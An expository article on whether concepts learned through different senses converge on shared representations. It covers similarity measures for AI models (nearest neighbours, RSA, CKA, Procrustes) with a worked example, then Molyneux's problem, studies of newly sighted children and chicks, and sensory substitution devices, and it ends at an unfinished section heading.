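# Do concepts learned through different senses converge on shared representations?

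## What it means for two learners to share a concept

Learners can learn about the same thing through different channels. A person can learn what a cube is by touching or seeing one, and a blind person can use a device that turns camera images into sound. Some AI models learn from text alone, others from images or audio alone. If such learners end up with the same concepts, their concepts have converged across channels. Philosophers have argued about this possibility since 1688, when William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Neuroscientists study it by scanning the brains of blind and sighted people. In machine learning, the dispute grew quickly after *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one representation of reality.

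A vision model trained on photographs has received dogs only as grids of coloured pixels. A language model has received the word "dog" alongside words like "bark", "leash" and "vet", but no pictures. People connect what they read about dogs with the dogs they see. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) opens with the example of someone who has read a story about dogs and may remember it when one bounds through a park. Two models trained separately need not represent dogs in similar ways.

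A modality is a channel through which a learner gets its data, such as sight, touch, hearing, text, images or audio. A concept, here, is whatever lets a learner recognize a kind of thing, tell it from other kinds, and apply what it learns about one instance to others. A representation is the internal state by which a brain or a model encodes an input. In a brain, this is a pattern of neural activity. In a model, it is usually the activation levels of the artificial neurons in one layer, written as an ordered list of numbers (a vector). The vector that a model assigns to an input is called that input's embedding. Inputs with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so the vector for "cat" points in a direction closer to that of "kitten" than to that of "truck".

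The individual numbers in a concept's vector have meaning only within their own model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) illustrates this with a model trained twice on the same data with the same algorithm. Because each run starts from different random numbers, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction after each run, but its relation to everything else will stay the same. To compare two learners, we therefore have to compare these relations or first find a mapping from one learner's vector space to the other's.

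"Representation" also has a more demanding sense in philosophy, where a representation is about something and can be mistaken. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates the difference with a problem due to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light. The state could represent dogs and be mistaken about the horse, or it could represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Its correlation with the world fits both readings. Two models could agree perfectly on how they arrange dogs and horses without resolving this ambiguity. One family of answers looks at what the rest of the system does with the state, which is a reason to prefer tests that require the system to use the representation. In what follows, the word has its engineering sense.

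### Three forms of convergence

"The same concept" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from people using the phrase in different senses.

The weakest form of sharing a concept is shared judgements, where two learners give the same answers about it. For example, both sort dogs from cars and accept that a dog is an animal. This test is the easiest to run on both people and models because it needs only their answers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call the equivalent property of networks functional similarity.

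Shared geometry is a stricter standard, which requires the same things to be close together or far apart in both learners' representations. If the photograph model places dogs close to wolves, farther from cats and much farther from cars, the text model does too.

In the strongest form of sharing, two learners' representations are interchangeable after a simple mapping. For example, the text model's representation of "dog", once mapped into the vision model, would have the same effects there as the vision model's own representation of "dog".

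Two learners can make the same judgements without arranging their representations in the same way. One might tell animals from vehicles by their look, while the other has memorised an answer sheet, with a separate code for every item. They agree on every item in the sheet, but the second learner's codes are all equally far apart, so there is no arrangement to share. A breed of dog missing from the sheet would expose the difference, and Klabunde and colleagues similarly warn that agreement on easy inputs may not extend to unfamiliar ones. It is safer to infer different representations from different answers. If two models' answers differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step from representation to answer accounts for the whole disagreement.

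Geometry can match fairly well even when interchange fails. Suppose a text model and a vision model agree on which breeds of dog resemble which, but the vision model also records coat colour in a component of its vectors so small that it barely affects the distances. The vision model's later layers use that component. If they are given the text model's vector for "spaniel", suitably rotated, they can identify the breed but have no information about the colour. This kind of failure is possible only when the match is partial, because if every distance agreed exactly, a rotation or reflection, plus a shift, would carry one set of points onto the other.

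The usual test of interchange is model stitching. Researchers run an input through the first layers of model A, then through a fitted mapping, then through the later layers of model B. If the combined model performs well, the two representations are compatible at that point. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) extends stitching to models of two different modalities. It also bounds the error after stitching in terms of how well the two geometries agree, which connects the two stronger forms mathematically.

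However, stitching can overstate how similar two models are. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Model Stitching* that a fitted mapping sometimes finds an input that yields good answers but differs from what the receiving layers normally receive. A stitched pair may also exploit cues that neither model had learned before, a failure that *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) aims to prevent. It therefore matters that the mapping is simple, because the more it can learn, the less we can infer about the two models from its success.

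Klabunde and colleagues list the maps that might count as simple enough, from least to most flexible. A permutation only renumbers the neurons. An orthogonal map rotates the space, possibly with a reflection, and preserves every distance and angle. A general linear map may also stretch some directions and squash others, and an affine map adds a shift. When a representation has more dimensions than there are test items, a linear map can generally send any arrangement of the items onto any other, so a perfect fit is worthless as evidence. A close fit implies shared geometry if the map is orthogonal, but not necessarily if the map can stretch the space. The three forms are therefore not strictly nested, because two codes can be interchangeable through an affine map even when their distances are quite different.

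*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) draws a related distinction between weak and strong alignment when comparing networks with brains. Weak alignment holds when an affine map takes one representation to the other, and strong alignment holds when single neurons match single neurons, up to reordering and rescaling. Both refine the strongest form, since they concern how closely two codes correspond.

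### Measuring shared geometry

All the standard measures start from $n$ paired inputs, such as $n$ photographs with their captions. Let $X$ be the table whose $i$-th row is the vision model's embedding of photograph $i$, and $Y$ the table whose $i$-th row is the language model's embedding of caption $i$. $X$ and $Y$ may have different numbers of columns.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over items. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in $X$, and $N_Y(i)$ the same for $Y$, then

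$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both models. Two unrelated models score about $k/n$ by chance, the figure used in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the exact value is $k/(n-1)$, since an item cannot be its own neighbour. For $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$ both are just under one per cent, but the difference matters when $n$ is small. What the score measures also depends on the size of the collection. The ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a dog may share little with it except showing animals if they come from a collection of a thousand, but may show the same breed in the same pose if they come from a million. With $k$ fixed, a bigger collection therefore tests fine structure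 (the arrangement of items within a category) more than coarse structure (the arrangement of the broad categories).

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of items in $X$, does the same in $Y$, and correlates the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances, usually by rank. RSA is high when both learners put the pairs in the same order from most alike to least alike. It doesn't require matching one learner's units to the other's, so a researcher can compare a brain scan with a language model.

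Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works on inner products where RSA usually works on distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe the idea behind it: first measure how similar the examples are to each other within each representation, then compare the two patterns of similarity. One subtracts the average embedding from each table (the "centring") and takes

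$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a helpful picture of the result, as the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity tables. RSA and CKA are close relatives, as Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, explain. The practical difference is that rank-based RSA discards the sizes of the distances, while CKA keeps sizes and so gives most weight to the items that stand far from the rest.

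Huh and colleagues preferred comparing nearest neighbours to using CKA for their main comparisons. CKA counts every pair of items, and they saw little reason to require that an orange be exactly as unlike Bill Gates in one model as in another. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare the relations that matter for recognising things, but it makes the test more lenient.

Finally there is the best orthogonal map, which goes by the name of Procrustes. One looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$ and measures what is left over:

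$$d^2=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^{2}=\lVert X\rVert_F^{2}+\lVert Y\rVert_F^{2}-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Because it produces an actual map, Procrustes connects geometry to interchange: one can take the map and try it out.

### An example by hand

In this invented example, an image model and a text model each represent dog, wolf, cat, lion and car as points in two dimensions. The image model places animals of similar build near each other, so dog is near wolf and cat is near lion. The text model places animals that appear in the same stories near each other, so dog is near cat and wolf is near lion. In the image model, dog is at (−3, 1), wolf at (−1, 2), cat at (−3, −3), lion at (0, −2) and car at (7, 2). The text model uses the same positions but swaps wolf and cat. The tables give squared distances, so smaller numbers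 mean greater similarity.

| Image model | dog | wolf | cat | lion | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | – | 5 | 16 | 18 | 101 |
| wolf | 5 | – | 29 | 17 | 64 |
| cat | 16 | 29 | – | 10 | 125 |
| lion | 18 | 17 | 10 | – | 65 |
| car | 101 | 64 | 125 | 65 | – |

| Text model | dog | wolf | cat | lion | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | – | 16 | 5 | 18 | 101 |
| wolf | 16 | – | 29 | 10 | 125 |
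| cat | 5 | 29 | – | 17 | 64 |
| lion | 18 | 10 | 17 | – | 65 |
| car | 101 | 125 | 64 | 65 | – |

The first measure compares each item's two nearest neighbours ($k=2$) in the two models. The dog's are wolf and cat in the image model and cat and wolf in the text model. Order doesn't matter, so the dog scores 2/2. The wolf (dog and lion), the cat (lion and dog) and the lion (cat and wolf) also have the same neighbours in both models and score 2/2. The car's are wolf and lion in the image model but cat and lion in the text model, so it scores 1/2. The average is $(1+1+1+1+0.5)/5=0.9$. Because each item has only four possible neighbours, chance alone would give 2/4, or 0.5, so 0.9 is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be with more items.

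With $k=1$, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in one model and the cat in the other, and the nearest neighbours of every other item differ too. The score is 0, below the chance level of 0.25, although the models are the same as in the first calculation.

RSA ranks the ten pairs by distance in each table and correlates the rankings. Four pairs keep their rank, four (dog–wolf, cat–lion, dog–cat and wolf–lion) move by two places, and two (wolf–car and cat–car) move by three. The squared differences add up to $4\times4+2\times9=34$, so the rank correlation is $1-6\times34/(10\times99)=0.79$.

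For CKA, the positions already average to zero, so no centring is necessary. Multiplying out gives

$$X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}64&8\\8&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}X=Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}68&18\\18&22\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries of the first sum to 4,233 and those of the second to 5,756, so CKA is $4233/5756=0.74$. Shuffling the text model's labels at random brings the average RSA to 0 but the average CKA only to 0.35. A raw CKA score is hard to interpret without such a baseline, and Gröger and colleagues show that the baseline for unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items.

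The Procrustes calculation uses the same product matrix, whose singular values are 64.9 and 3.9. Each layout has a squared size of 90, so the squared distance between them after the best rotation or reflection is $90+90-2\times68.9=42.2$. The distance is therefore 6.5, and each layout's size is 9.5. Gröger and colleagues subtract the ratio of distance to size from 1 to get a score, which here is about 0.3.

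If we use the map to move the image model's five points into the text model's space and look up the closest item to each, the car comes out as "car", but the dog comes out as "wolf", the wolf as "lion", the cat as "dog" and the lion as "cat". So two models can have a neighbour score of 0.9 and an RSA of 0.79, and the map between them can keep animals separate from cars, yet still misname every animal.

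### Three kinds of AI system

What a given score is worth depends on how the models came to be, and three cases need separate treatment.

In the simplest case, developers train one model on images and another on text, and nothing in training pushes the two to agree. Any agreement between them must come from the data, the learning methods or the world behind the data. These pairs provide the cleanest evidence, but the two models are less independent than they seem, because sighted people wrote nearly all of the text. Ramidi and Scharp go further and ask whether the common structure reflects meaning as such or merely the fact that all the data come from humans on Earth. Some vision models were also trained with language. CLIP, for example, learned from images paired with their captions.

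A second design joins two finished models with an adapter, a small network that converts the output of a vision encoder into inputs for a language model. LLaVA, for example, uses a two-layer adapter. The adapter is trained on paired images and text, so some of the agreement between the models is taught. The evidence for convergence therefore depends on how little the adapter has to do. If a single linear map suffices, the language model's representations presumably already had a structure that suited the visual information. If the adapter is large, or if developers also retrain the language model, it is difficult to tell which part produced the agreement.

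Other systems learn from several modalities from the start. CLIP, taken as a whole, is one of these. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Other models process images and text in a single network. Developers train such systems to relate pictures of dogs to the word "dog", so it is unsurprising that they do. The open question is whether the same internal components serve both modalities or two sets of components run side by side and meet only near the output.

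Most people are in this last situation, with sight, touch, hearing and speech arriving together from infancy. This is why the human evidence depends so heavily on people who have lacked a sense from birth or gained one late.

### The main positions

Cognitive scientists had a version of this dispute long before large AI models existed. On amodal accounts, a concept is an abstract code separate from the senses through which a person acquired it, so a blind person and a sighted person can have the same concept of a dog. On grounded accounts, thinking of a dog partly consists of reactivating the sights, sounds and feel of dogs, so someone who has never seen a dog has a partly different concept from someone who has. On mixed accounts, a concept has an abstract core and components tied to particular senses, and blind and sighted people's concepts should differ mainly in those components.

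In machine learning, Huh and colleagues take the Platonic position that networks with different data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. On this view, images and text are two projections of one world, and a good enough model of either recovers that world's structure. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on its wall. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that when one modality carries information that another lacks, agreement can only go as far as the information they share. Landau and Keren accept that models may develop similar useful structures, but object to inferring from this that the structures represent a single reality.

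Gröger and colleagues defend an "Aristotelian" claim that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them or the overall layout. This is weaker than the Platonic claim because models with a fully shared geometry also share neighbourhoods, but models can share neighbourhoods without sharing the full geometry.

Koepke and colleagues borrow a term from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each kind of animal lives in its own perceptual world, or Umwelt. A tick's Umwelt consists of gradients of warmth, and a bat's consists of echoes. In their view, the Umwelten of vision models and language models overlap because the models share broad categories, but the models order things differently within a category. Under both the Aristotelian and Umwelt positions, we should expect some agreement on neighbours but not a common global layout. The positions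 differ on how small a neighbourhood can get before the agreement disappears.

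## Recognising by sight what was known by touch

In July 1688 William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician, wrote to the philosopher John Locke about a man born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a globe by touch. Molyneux asked whether the man, if he gained his sight and saw the two objects on a table, could say which was which before touching them. Locke printed a version of the question in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* traces the arguments about it up to the present.

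If the man succeeds at once, both senses may use a single spatial code, so that a seen corner and a felt corner produce the same kind of internal state. Or each sense may have its own code, and the brain may have an inborn translation between them. As Schwenkler notes in *Do things look the way they feel?*, we could not tell which from his success alone. If the man fails, the two senses could still have something in common. He would fail if the two codes had the same geometry but he lacked the mapping between them, as with two embedding spaces that differ only by a rotation.

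### The first answers

Molyneux answered no. He argued that the man knows how a cube feels but has not yet learned how a corner that pressed unevenly on his hand will look. Locke agreed, and added that the man would be unable to name the shapes with certainty "at first sight".

George Berkeley went further in 1709, denying that a seen square and a felt square were the same sort of thing. He accepted that if they were, the man would know the square as soon as he saw it, since he would only be receiving a familiar idea through a new sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Question*, Berkeley thought that a seen line and a touched line could not even be added together to make a longer line.

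Gottfried Leibniz answered yes, provided the man knew that the two shapes in front of him were a globe and a cube and had time to get used to seeing. He could then work out which was which from geometry, because a globe is symmetrical in every direction and a cube is not. Locke was asking about the first glance, so he and Leibniz disagree less than their answers suggest. According to the newsletter Love & Philosophy, the philosopher Janet Levin distinguishes between testing someone in the first instant after the bandages come off and testing them once they can see properly. In the later test, the person must still identify the shape by perception and not by inference.

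In 1728 the surgeon William Cheselden described a boy who, after a cataract operation, thought that everything he saw was touching his eyes. Berkeley took the case as confirmation of his view. Voltaire and Diderot, among others, found it ambiguous, partly because a newly treated eye may need time to recover. The same disagreement arose again almost three centuries later, over much better data.

### Children who gained sight

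Few people now meet Molyneux's conditions, because doctors in rich countries treat curable blindness in infancy. Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues found five such people through Project Prakash, an Indian programme that treats blind children, and published their results in 2011. The patients were 8 to 17 years old. Four had been born with dense cataracts in both eyes and the fifth with clouded corneas. Before surgery they could all tell light from dark, and two could tell where a bright light was coming from, but none could make out shapes.

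The researchers tested each child within 48 hours of treatment on the first eye. They used 20 pairs of solids made of toy building blocks, large enough that blurred vision should not matter. The child examined one object and then tried to pick the identical one from a pair. The child felt all the objects in the touch-to-touch task and saw all of them in the sight-to-sight task. In the touch-to-sight task, the child felt the first object and had to pick its match by sight.

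The children averaged 98% when matching touch to touch and 92% when matching sight to sight. They averaged 58% from touch to sight, where guessing gives 50%, and no child did significantly better than guessing. If each child completed all 20 pairs, 58% means 58 right answers out of 100. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about one time in fifteen. The results are therefore consistent with a weak transfer between the senses, but not with touch-to-sight accuracy close to the 92% the children scored by sight alone.

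Three of the children took a second test with new objects of a similar kind. They had received no training in between, only everyday visual experience, and they now averaged close to 80% when recognising by sight what they had touched. Later accounts tend to give the delay as five days, but going by the test dates, one boy returned after five days, another after seven, and the third after four and a half months. Still, the two who returned within about a week both scored well above chance.

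The improvement may be faster still in younger children. In *Rapid Integration of Tactile and Visual Information by a Newly Sighted Child*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016) followed a Tibetan girl from the moment she first saw. After 24 minutes she was reaching accurately for objects. After about 32 hours she could recognise by sight an object she had earlier held and seen at the same time, and on the third day she recognised by sight an object she had only held. On the second day she had failed to match touch with sight, but she had also failed to match touch with touch and sight with sight, so her trouble then was not specific to crossing between senses. It may have involved remembering the object or understanding the task.

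In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (2023), Maimon, Netzer and colleagues studied eight children in Ethiopia four to six days after their operations. Only two, boys of 11 and 13, were born with cataracts in both eyes. Each boy felt a wooden shape inside an opaque bag and pointed to the match among shapes he could see, which were either solid blocks or flat figures on a screen. Both got 9 out of 10 right. A third boy, born with a cataract in one eye, got 6 out of 10.

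That third score is odd. He had presumably been using his good eye together with his hands for 14 years, yet he did worse than two boys who had been able to see for less than a week. With ten trials each, luck could explain much of the difference, but his low score is still a reason not to rely heavily on the two high ones.

The same study included a geometry test that involved no touch. The children looked at six figures and had to find the one that broke a rule, such as a triangle among four-sided shapes. The two boys born with cataracts in both eyes averaged 53%, compared with 38% for two children of similar age who had lost the sight of one eye through injury. Guessing would give about 17%. Maimon and colleagues take this as a sign that people grasp geometry independently of visual experience. The result fits that idea, but four children are too few to establish it. The boys had also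 had several days of looking at things before the test, so it doesn't show what they could do when they first saw.

### Whether the children could see shapes

Schwenkler argues that Held's experiment did not test Molyneux's question. A child can use colour, shadow or rough outline to match a seen object with an identical one viewed from the same angle. None of these helps in matching a seen object with a felt one, which requires a representation of the shape itself. A child who saw only patches and edges could therefore score 92% when matching by sight alone, but fail the touch-to-sight task because they did not yet have a visual representation of shape to compare with the felt one.

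He has good evidence that newly sighted people see in this way. In another study by the same group, three patients tested between two weeks and three months after surgery looked at pictures of cubes and pyramids with shaded faces, and reported a separate object for each face. When they were shown photographs of everyday things, they pointed to regions of different colour or brightness as if each were an object.

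This explains the failure better than the recovery. If the patients were still splitting solids into facets weeks after surgery, and matching requires seeing whole solids, the two boys who returned within a week should have failed again. Held and colleagues used the same evidence to argue that the children had not learned to see in three dimensions. They suggested that the children were matching flat features that both senses pick up, such as corners, edges and curves. The results from the Ethiopian boys fit that suggestion, because neither could combine the images from his two eyes to see depth, yet both matched felt solids to seen ones. Schwenkler could reply that some simpler visual deficit cleared up within days, and Held's data don't rule that out.

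Philosophers have proposed several ways to repair the experiment. Schwenkler would let the objects move or the viewers walk around them, because motion seems to help newly sighted people bind facets together. Five months after his operation, a patient known as MM described a stationary drawing of a cube as "a square with lines", but he saw a cube as soon as the drawing appeared to rotate in depth. In *How to Test Molyneux's Question Empirically* (2013), Connolly objects that this redesign would work only if people could use depth cues as soon as they gain sight, which is doubtful. He prefers Schwenkler's other proposal, which is to use flat shapes instead of solids, an idea that goes back to Diderot in 1749.

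Flat shapes are easier than solid ones for newly sighted people to recognise by sight, but harder for blind people to recognise by touch. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, points out that blind people know objects mainly as solids and find raised-line drawings difficult to identify by touch. Many blind children make mistakes even with simple outlines, and some are unsure whether a shape needs an unbroken contour. Cheng accepts that training before surgery could fix this.

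Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, raises a problem that training would not fix. A child who sees four disconnected corners could reason that they go better with the square than with the circle, much as Leibniz imagined the man reasoning from symmetry, and so succeed even if sight and touch shared no spatial code. Shapes that are easier to see are also easier to reason about, so using them makes a failure more informative but a success less informative. Clarke suggests using differences between perception and inference, such as perception's speed, to tell them apart. A test with flat shapes, practice at feeling outlines beforehand and a tight time limit would improve on Held's, but it would still depend on eyes and a visual cortex that had gone years without normal use.

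### Chicks hatched in the dark

Newborn animals avoid that last difficulty. Human newborns have been tested too. Babies in one study looked more at a shape they had felt in the mouth. Babies who had held a shape in the right hand looked more at a new shape, which also suggests that they recognised the one they had held. But Held and colleagues noted that other researchers had trouble replicating such results, and even a baby a few hours old has had some visual experience.

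Chicks hatch with working eyes and legs, and a day in darkness does them no harm. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) hatched chicks in complete darkness and left each one with wooden cubes for at least 24 hours. Some chicks had smooth cubes and the others had cubes with metal bolts sticking out of the sides. Chicks become attached to whatever they first live with and later approach it, a process called imprinting, so the researchers did not need to train them. Each chick then went into a lit arena, where it could see for the first time. The arena had a smooth cube in one corner and a bumpy one in another, both behind mesh.

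Of 103 chicks, 72 went near one of the cubes within six minutes. Those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61.1% of their choosing time near the smooth one, compared with 45.0% for those that had lived with bumpy cubes (p = 0.004). The difference appeared in the first minute. Most of it came from the chicks that had lived with smooth cubes, since the other group's 45.0% is too close to an even split to show a preference for bumpy cubes on its own.

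This is the best evidence that an animal can carry something from touch to sight without having experienced the two together. The chicks were not recovering from impaired vision, and it is hard to believe they were reasoning about symmetry. But Versace and colleagues gave them a simpler problem than Molyneux's. Both objects were cubes, and a chick could tell them apart by one crude property, roughly how uneven each was. Touch and sight might be innately linked for that property even if they are not for shape in general. Chicks are also far more developed at hatching than human babies are at birth, so the result does not apply directly to people.

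### Learning a mapping or learning to see

In *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*, Bikić and Pernice (2025) read Held's result as showing that no structure-preserving mapping links what two senses encode unless a person experiences both together. The second round of tests counts against so strong a reading, because the three children matched objects that were not in the first test, after little practice and no instruction. Schwenkler gives the look and taste of a banana as an example of a link that people can learn only by association. Learning that link doesn't help anyone work out how an unfamiliar fruit will taste from how it looks. If seen and felt shapes were related as arbitrarily as that, the children would have had to learn each new block separately. Instead, what they learned carried over to new blocks, at least similar ones, which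 requires some structure common to both codes, even if only that corners go with corners and curves with curves. A few examples can then establish the rest of the mapping, much as a modest set of paired examples can connect two separately trained AI models.

Newer work on touch supports the same conclusion. In *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* (Badde, Sourav and colleagues, 2026), people felt a brief vibration on each hand and reported which came first. Sighted people get worse at this when they cross their arms, because they automatically locate a touch in the space around them as well as on the body. People born with cataracts that were removed between the ages of two months and 21 years showed no such effect when all the signals were vibrations. When the researchers mixed in sounds from loudspeakers, crossing their arms impaired them about as much as it did sighted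 people. So they could locate touch in the same external space that sight uses, but did so only when the task encouraged it.

Held and Maimon's groups agree on how quickly newly sighted children learn to match sight with touch, but they draw opposite conclusions. Held and colleagues say that a child who fails on the second day and succeeds a week later has learned the link, though they allow that the neural connections may already have been in place. Maimon and colleagues think such fast learning more likely uncovers a link that was there from birth. The scores and delays can't settle the question. During an ordinary week, the child sees her own hands around a cup hundreds of times, which could teach her the link, but she also gets better at seeing, which could allow an existing link to start working. Held and colleagues asked whether the skill would appear if children used both senses but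 never saw and touched the same object at once. Testing this would require a newly sighted child to spend her first week without touching anything she looks at.

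## Sensory substitution devices

A blind person can also receive visual information without gaining sight. A sensory substitution device uses one sense to deliver information normally received through another, usually by turning camera images into touch or sound. Users have to learn what the new signals mean, but they receive them through skin or ears they have used all their lives.

### How a picture becomes a touch or a sound

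The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described the first well-known device in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969). The user sat in a dental chair and steered a television camera. The back of the chair held 400 vibrators in a 20-by-20 grid about 25 centimetres across, and each one vibrated when its part of the picture was bright. A white triangle in front of the camera produced a triangle of vibration on the user's back. Some later devices use a smaller grid of electrodes on the tongue.

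The ear has no surface on which to lay out a picture, so a sound device needs a less direct code. *An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations* (Meijer, 1992) presented the code behind The vOICe, which scans an image column by column from left to right, usually in about a second. A pixel's height sets its pitch, and its brightness sets its loudness. All the pixels in a column sound together, like a chord, and a click marks the start of each image.

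The vOICe's *Image to Sound Mapping* gives the usual ways of choosing the pitches. In one of them, each row is higher than the row below it by the same ratio. With $N$ rows, counted from the bottom, row $i$ has the frequency

$$f_i=f_1\left(\frac{f_N}{f_1}\right)^{(i-1)/(N-1)}.$$

Suppose that an image has only four rows and four columns, that the scan lasts one second, and that the pitches run from 500 to 5,000 hertz. The rows then sound at 500, 1,077, 2,321 and 5,000 hertz, and each column lasts a quarter of a second. White lines on a black background would sound like this:

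| Line | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, rising to the right | 500 | 1,077 | 2,321 | 5,000 |
| Diagonal, falling to the right | 5,000 | 2,321 | 1,077 | 500 |
| Horizontal, in the second row | 1,077 | 1,077 | 1,077 | 1,077 |
| Vertical, in the second column | silence | all four pitches | silence | silence |

The original version of The vOICe used 64 rows and 64 columns, so the four steps of the rising diagonal become a smooth upward glide. A *New Scientist* article reproduced in The vOICe's *Introduction and Overview* spells the sound of the rising line "ooiieep" and the sound of the falling line "eeiioop".

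Some changes to the picture have simple effects on the sound. Moving a line to the right delays its sound, and moving it up raises every pitch by the same ratio. Rotation has a more complicated effect. If the horizontal line in the table is turned upright, its long steady note becomes a short burst of several notes. The two look like the same line at different angles, but they sound so different to an untrained ear that the user has to learn that they represent the same shape.

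### What trained users can do

In *Seeing with the skin*, White, Saunders and colleagues (1970) tested the dental-chair device on 25 people born blind, five who had lost their sight in childhood, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people, though not everyone did every task. Seven of the people born blind each practised for over 40 hours with about 25 objects, such as a coffee cup and a telephone. They could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, but by its fifth appearance they often needed less than 10 seconds. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. In a harder test, six experienced blind users judged which way a checkerboard was tilting. They were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average, compared with 97% and 2.8 seconds for sighted people looking at a screen.

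The vOICe can convey finer detail. Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi (2012), in *‘Visual’ Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution*, gave an eye test to nine adults who had been blind from birth or soon after and had trained for 32.5 to 101 hours. On each trial they heard a letter E converted to sound and said which of four ways it pointed. Their scores ranged from 20/600 to 20/200, where 20/200 means reading at 20 feet what a normal eye can read at 200. Five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *How well do you see what you hear?*, calculate that an image 176 pixels wide, covering about the same field of view as in this test, can support an acuity of 20/160 to 20/240 at best. The best user therefore extracted nearly all the detail in the image. Users took about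 nine seconds per letter, but they had not been told to hurry.

Newly sighted people struggle to find the objects in a scene, which is harder than recognising one letter. Reich and Amedi (2015), in *'Visual’ parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods*, trained seven people born blind for about 70 hours and then asked them whether a picture contained one, two or three objects. They got 84.1% right overall, 84.3% for single shaded solids and 73% for pairs of overlapping shapes. Seven sighted people who had never used the device got 61.3% overall, but their scores on the solids and the overlapping shapes were not significantly better than chance.

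The trained users also outperformed the three newly sighted patients who, in similar tests, had taken each face of a shaded cube for a separate object. The comparison is not quite fair, because the patients had to describe what they saw in their own words, while the device users chose between three answers. A trainer had also shown the device users how solid objects turn into flat pictures.

People can learn simple faces in less time. After ten hours of training, six blind and ten sighted people all identified drawings of happy, sad and neutral faces, along with houses and geometrical shapes, more than 85% of the time. One of the nine people who took the eye test learned to recognise expressions on a live face. In *Are Supramodality and Cross-Modal Plasticity the Yin and Yang of Brain Development?*, Cecchetti, Kupers and colleagues (2016) describe people born blind who used a tongue display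 to detect and avoid obstacles. After brief training with another device, the EyeCane, blind people got through mazes about as quickly as sighted people and with about as many collisions.

Few blind people use these devices in daily life, however. *iReach* (2025) attributes this to the amount of sound or touch the devices produce, which tends to overload the user. A person who takes ten seconds to recognise a cup with a device could probably identify it faster by reaching out and touching it.

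### Why the user has to move the camera

White and colleagues asked people to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, people were still near chance after 60 trials. When the researchers corrected their mistakes, they reached 60% correct after 54 trials and took about six seconds per answer. When they were corrected and could also sweep the camera over the shapes, they reached 100% within the same number of trials and answered in a second or less.

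Moving the camera themselves also led people to describe objects in front of them, whereas with a fixed camera they described sensations on their backs. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image.

A plausible explanation is that movement lets the user separate events on the skin from events in the room. When the user turns the camera, the whole pattern slides across the back by an amount that depends on how far the camera turned. An itch or a faulty vibrator would stay where it was. The simplest cause of a pattern that moves in exact step with the user's hand is a stationary object outside the body. Eye movements shift the image on the retina in the same predictable way. White and colleagues proposed that this match between a person's movements and the changing signal is necessary and sufficient for perceiving a stable outside world.

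This evidence is weak support for such a strong claim. Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, note that it consists mostly of users' descriptions of their experience, and that the most quoted description is by a philosophy student. Ducking is better evidence because it is less likely to mislead unintentionally, but White and colleagues report it only as an anecdote. Movement also matters less for recognition once people have practised. Experienced blind users could tell vertical from horizontal lines in 1.2 seconds, almost without error, while hardly moving the camera. They still needed to scan a tilted checkerboard to tell which edge was nearer.

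### Brain responses to pictures that arrive as sound

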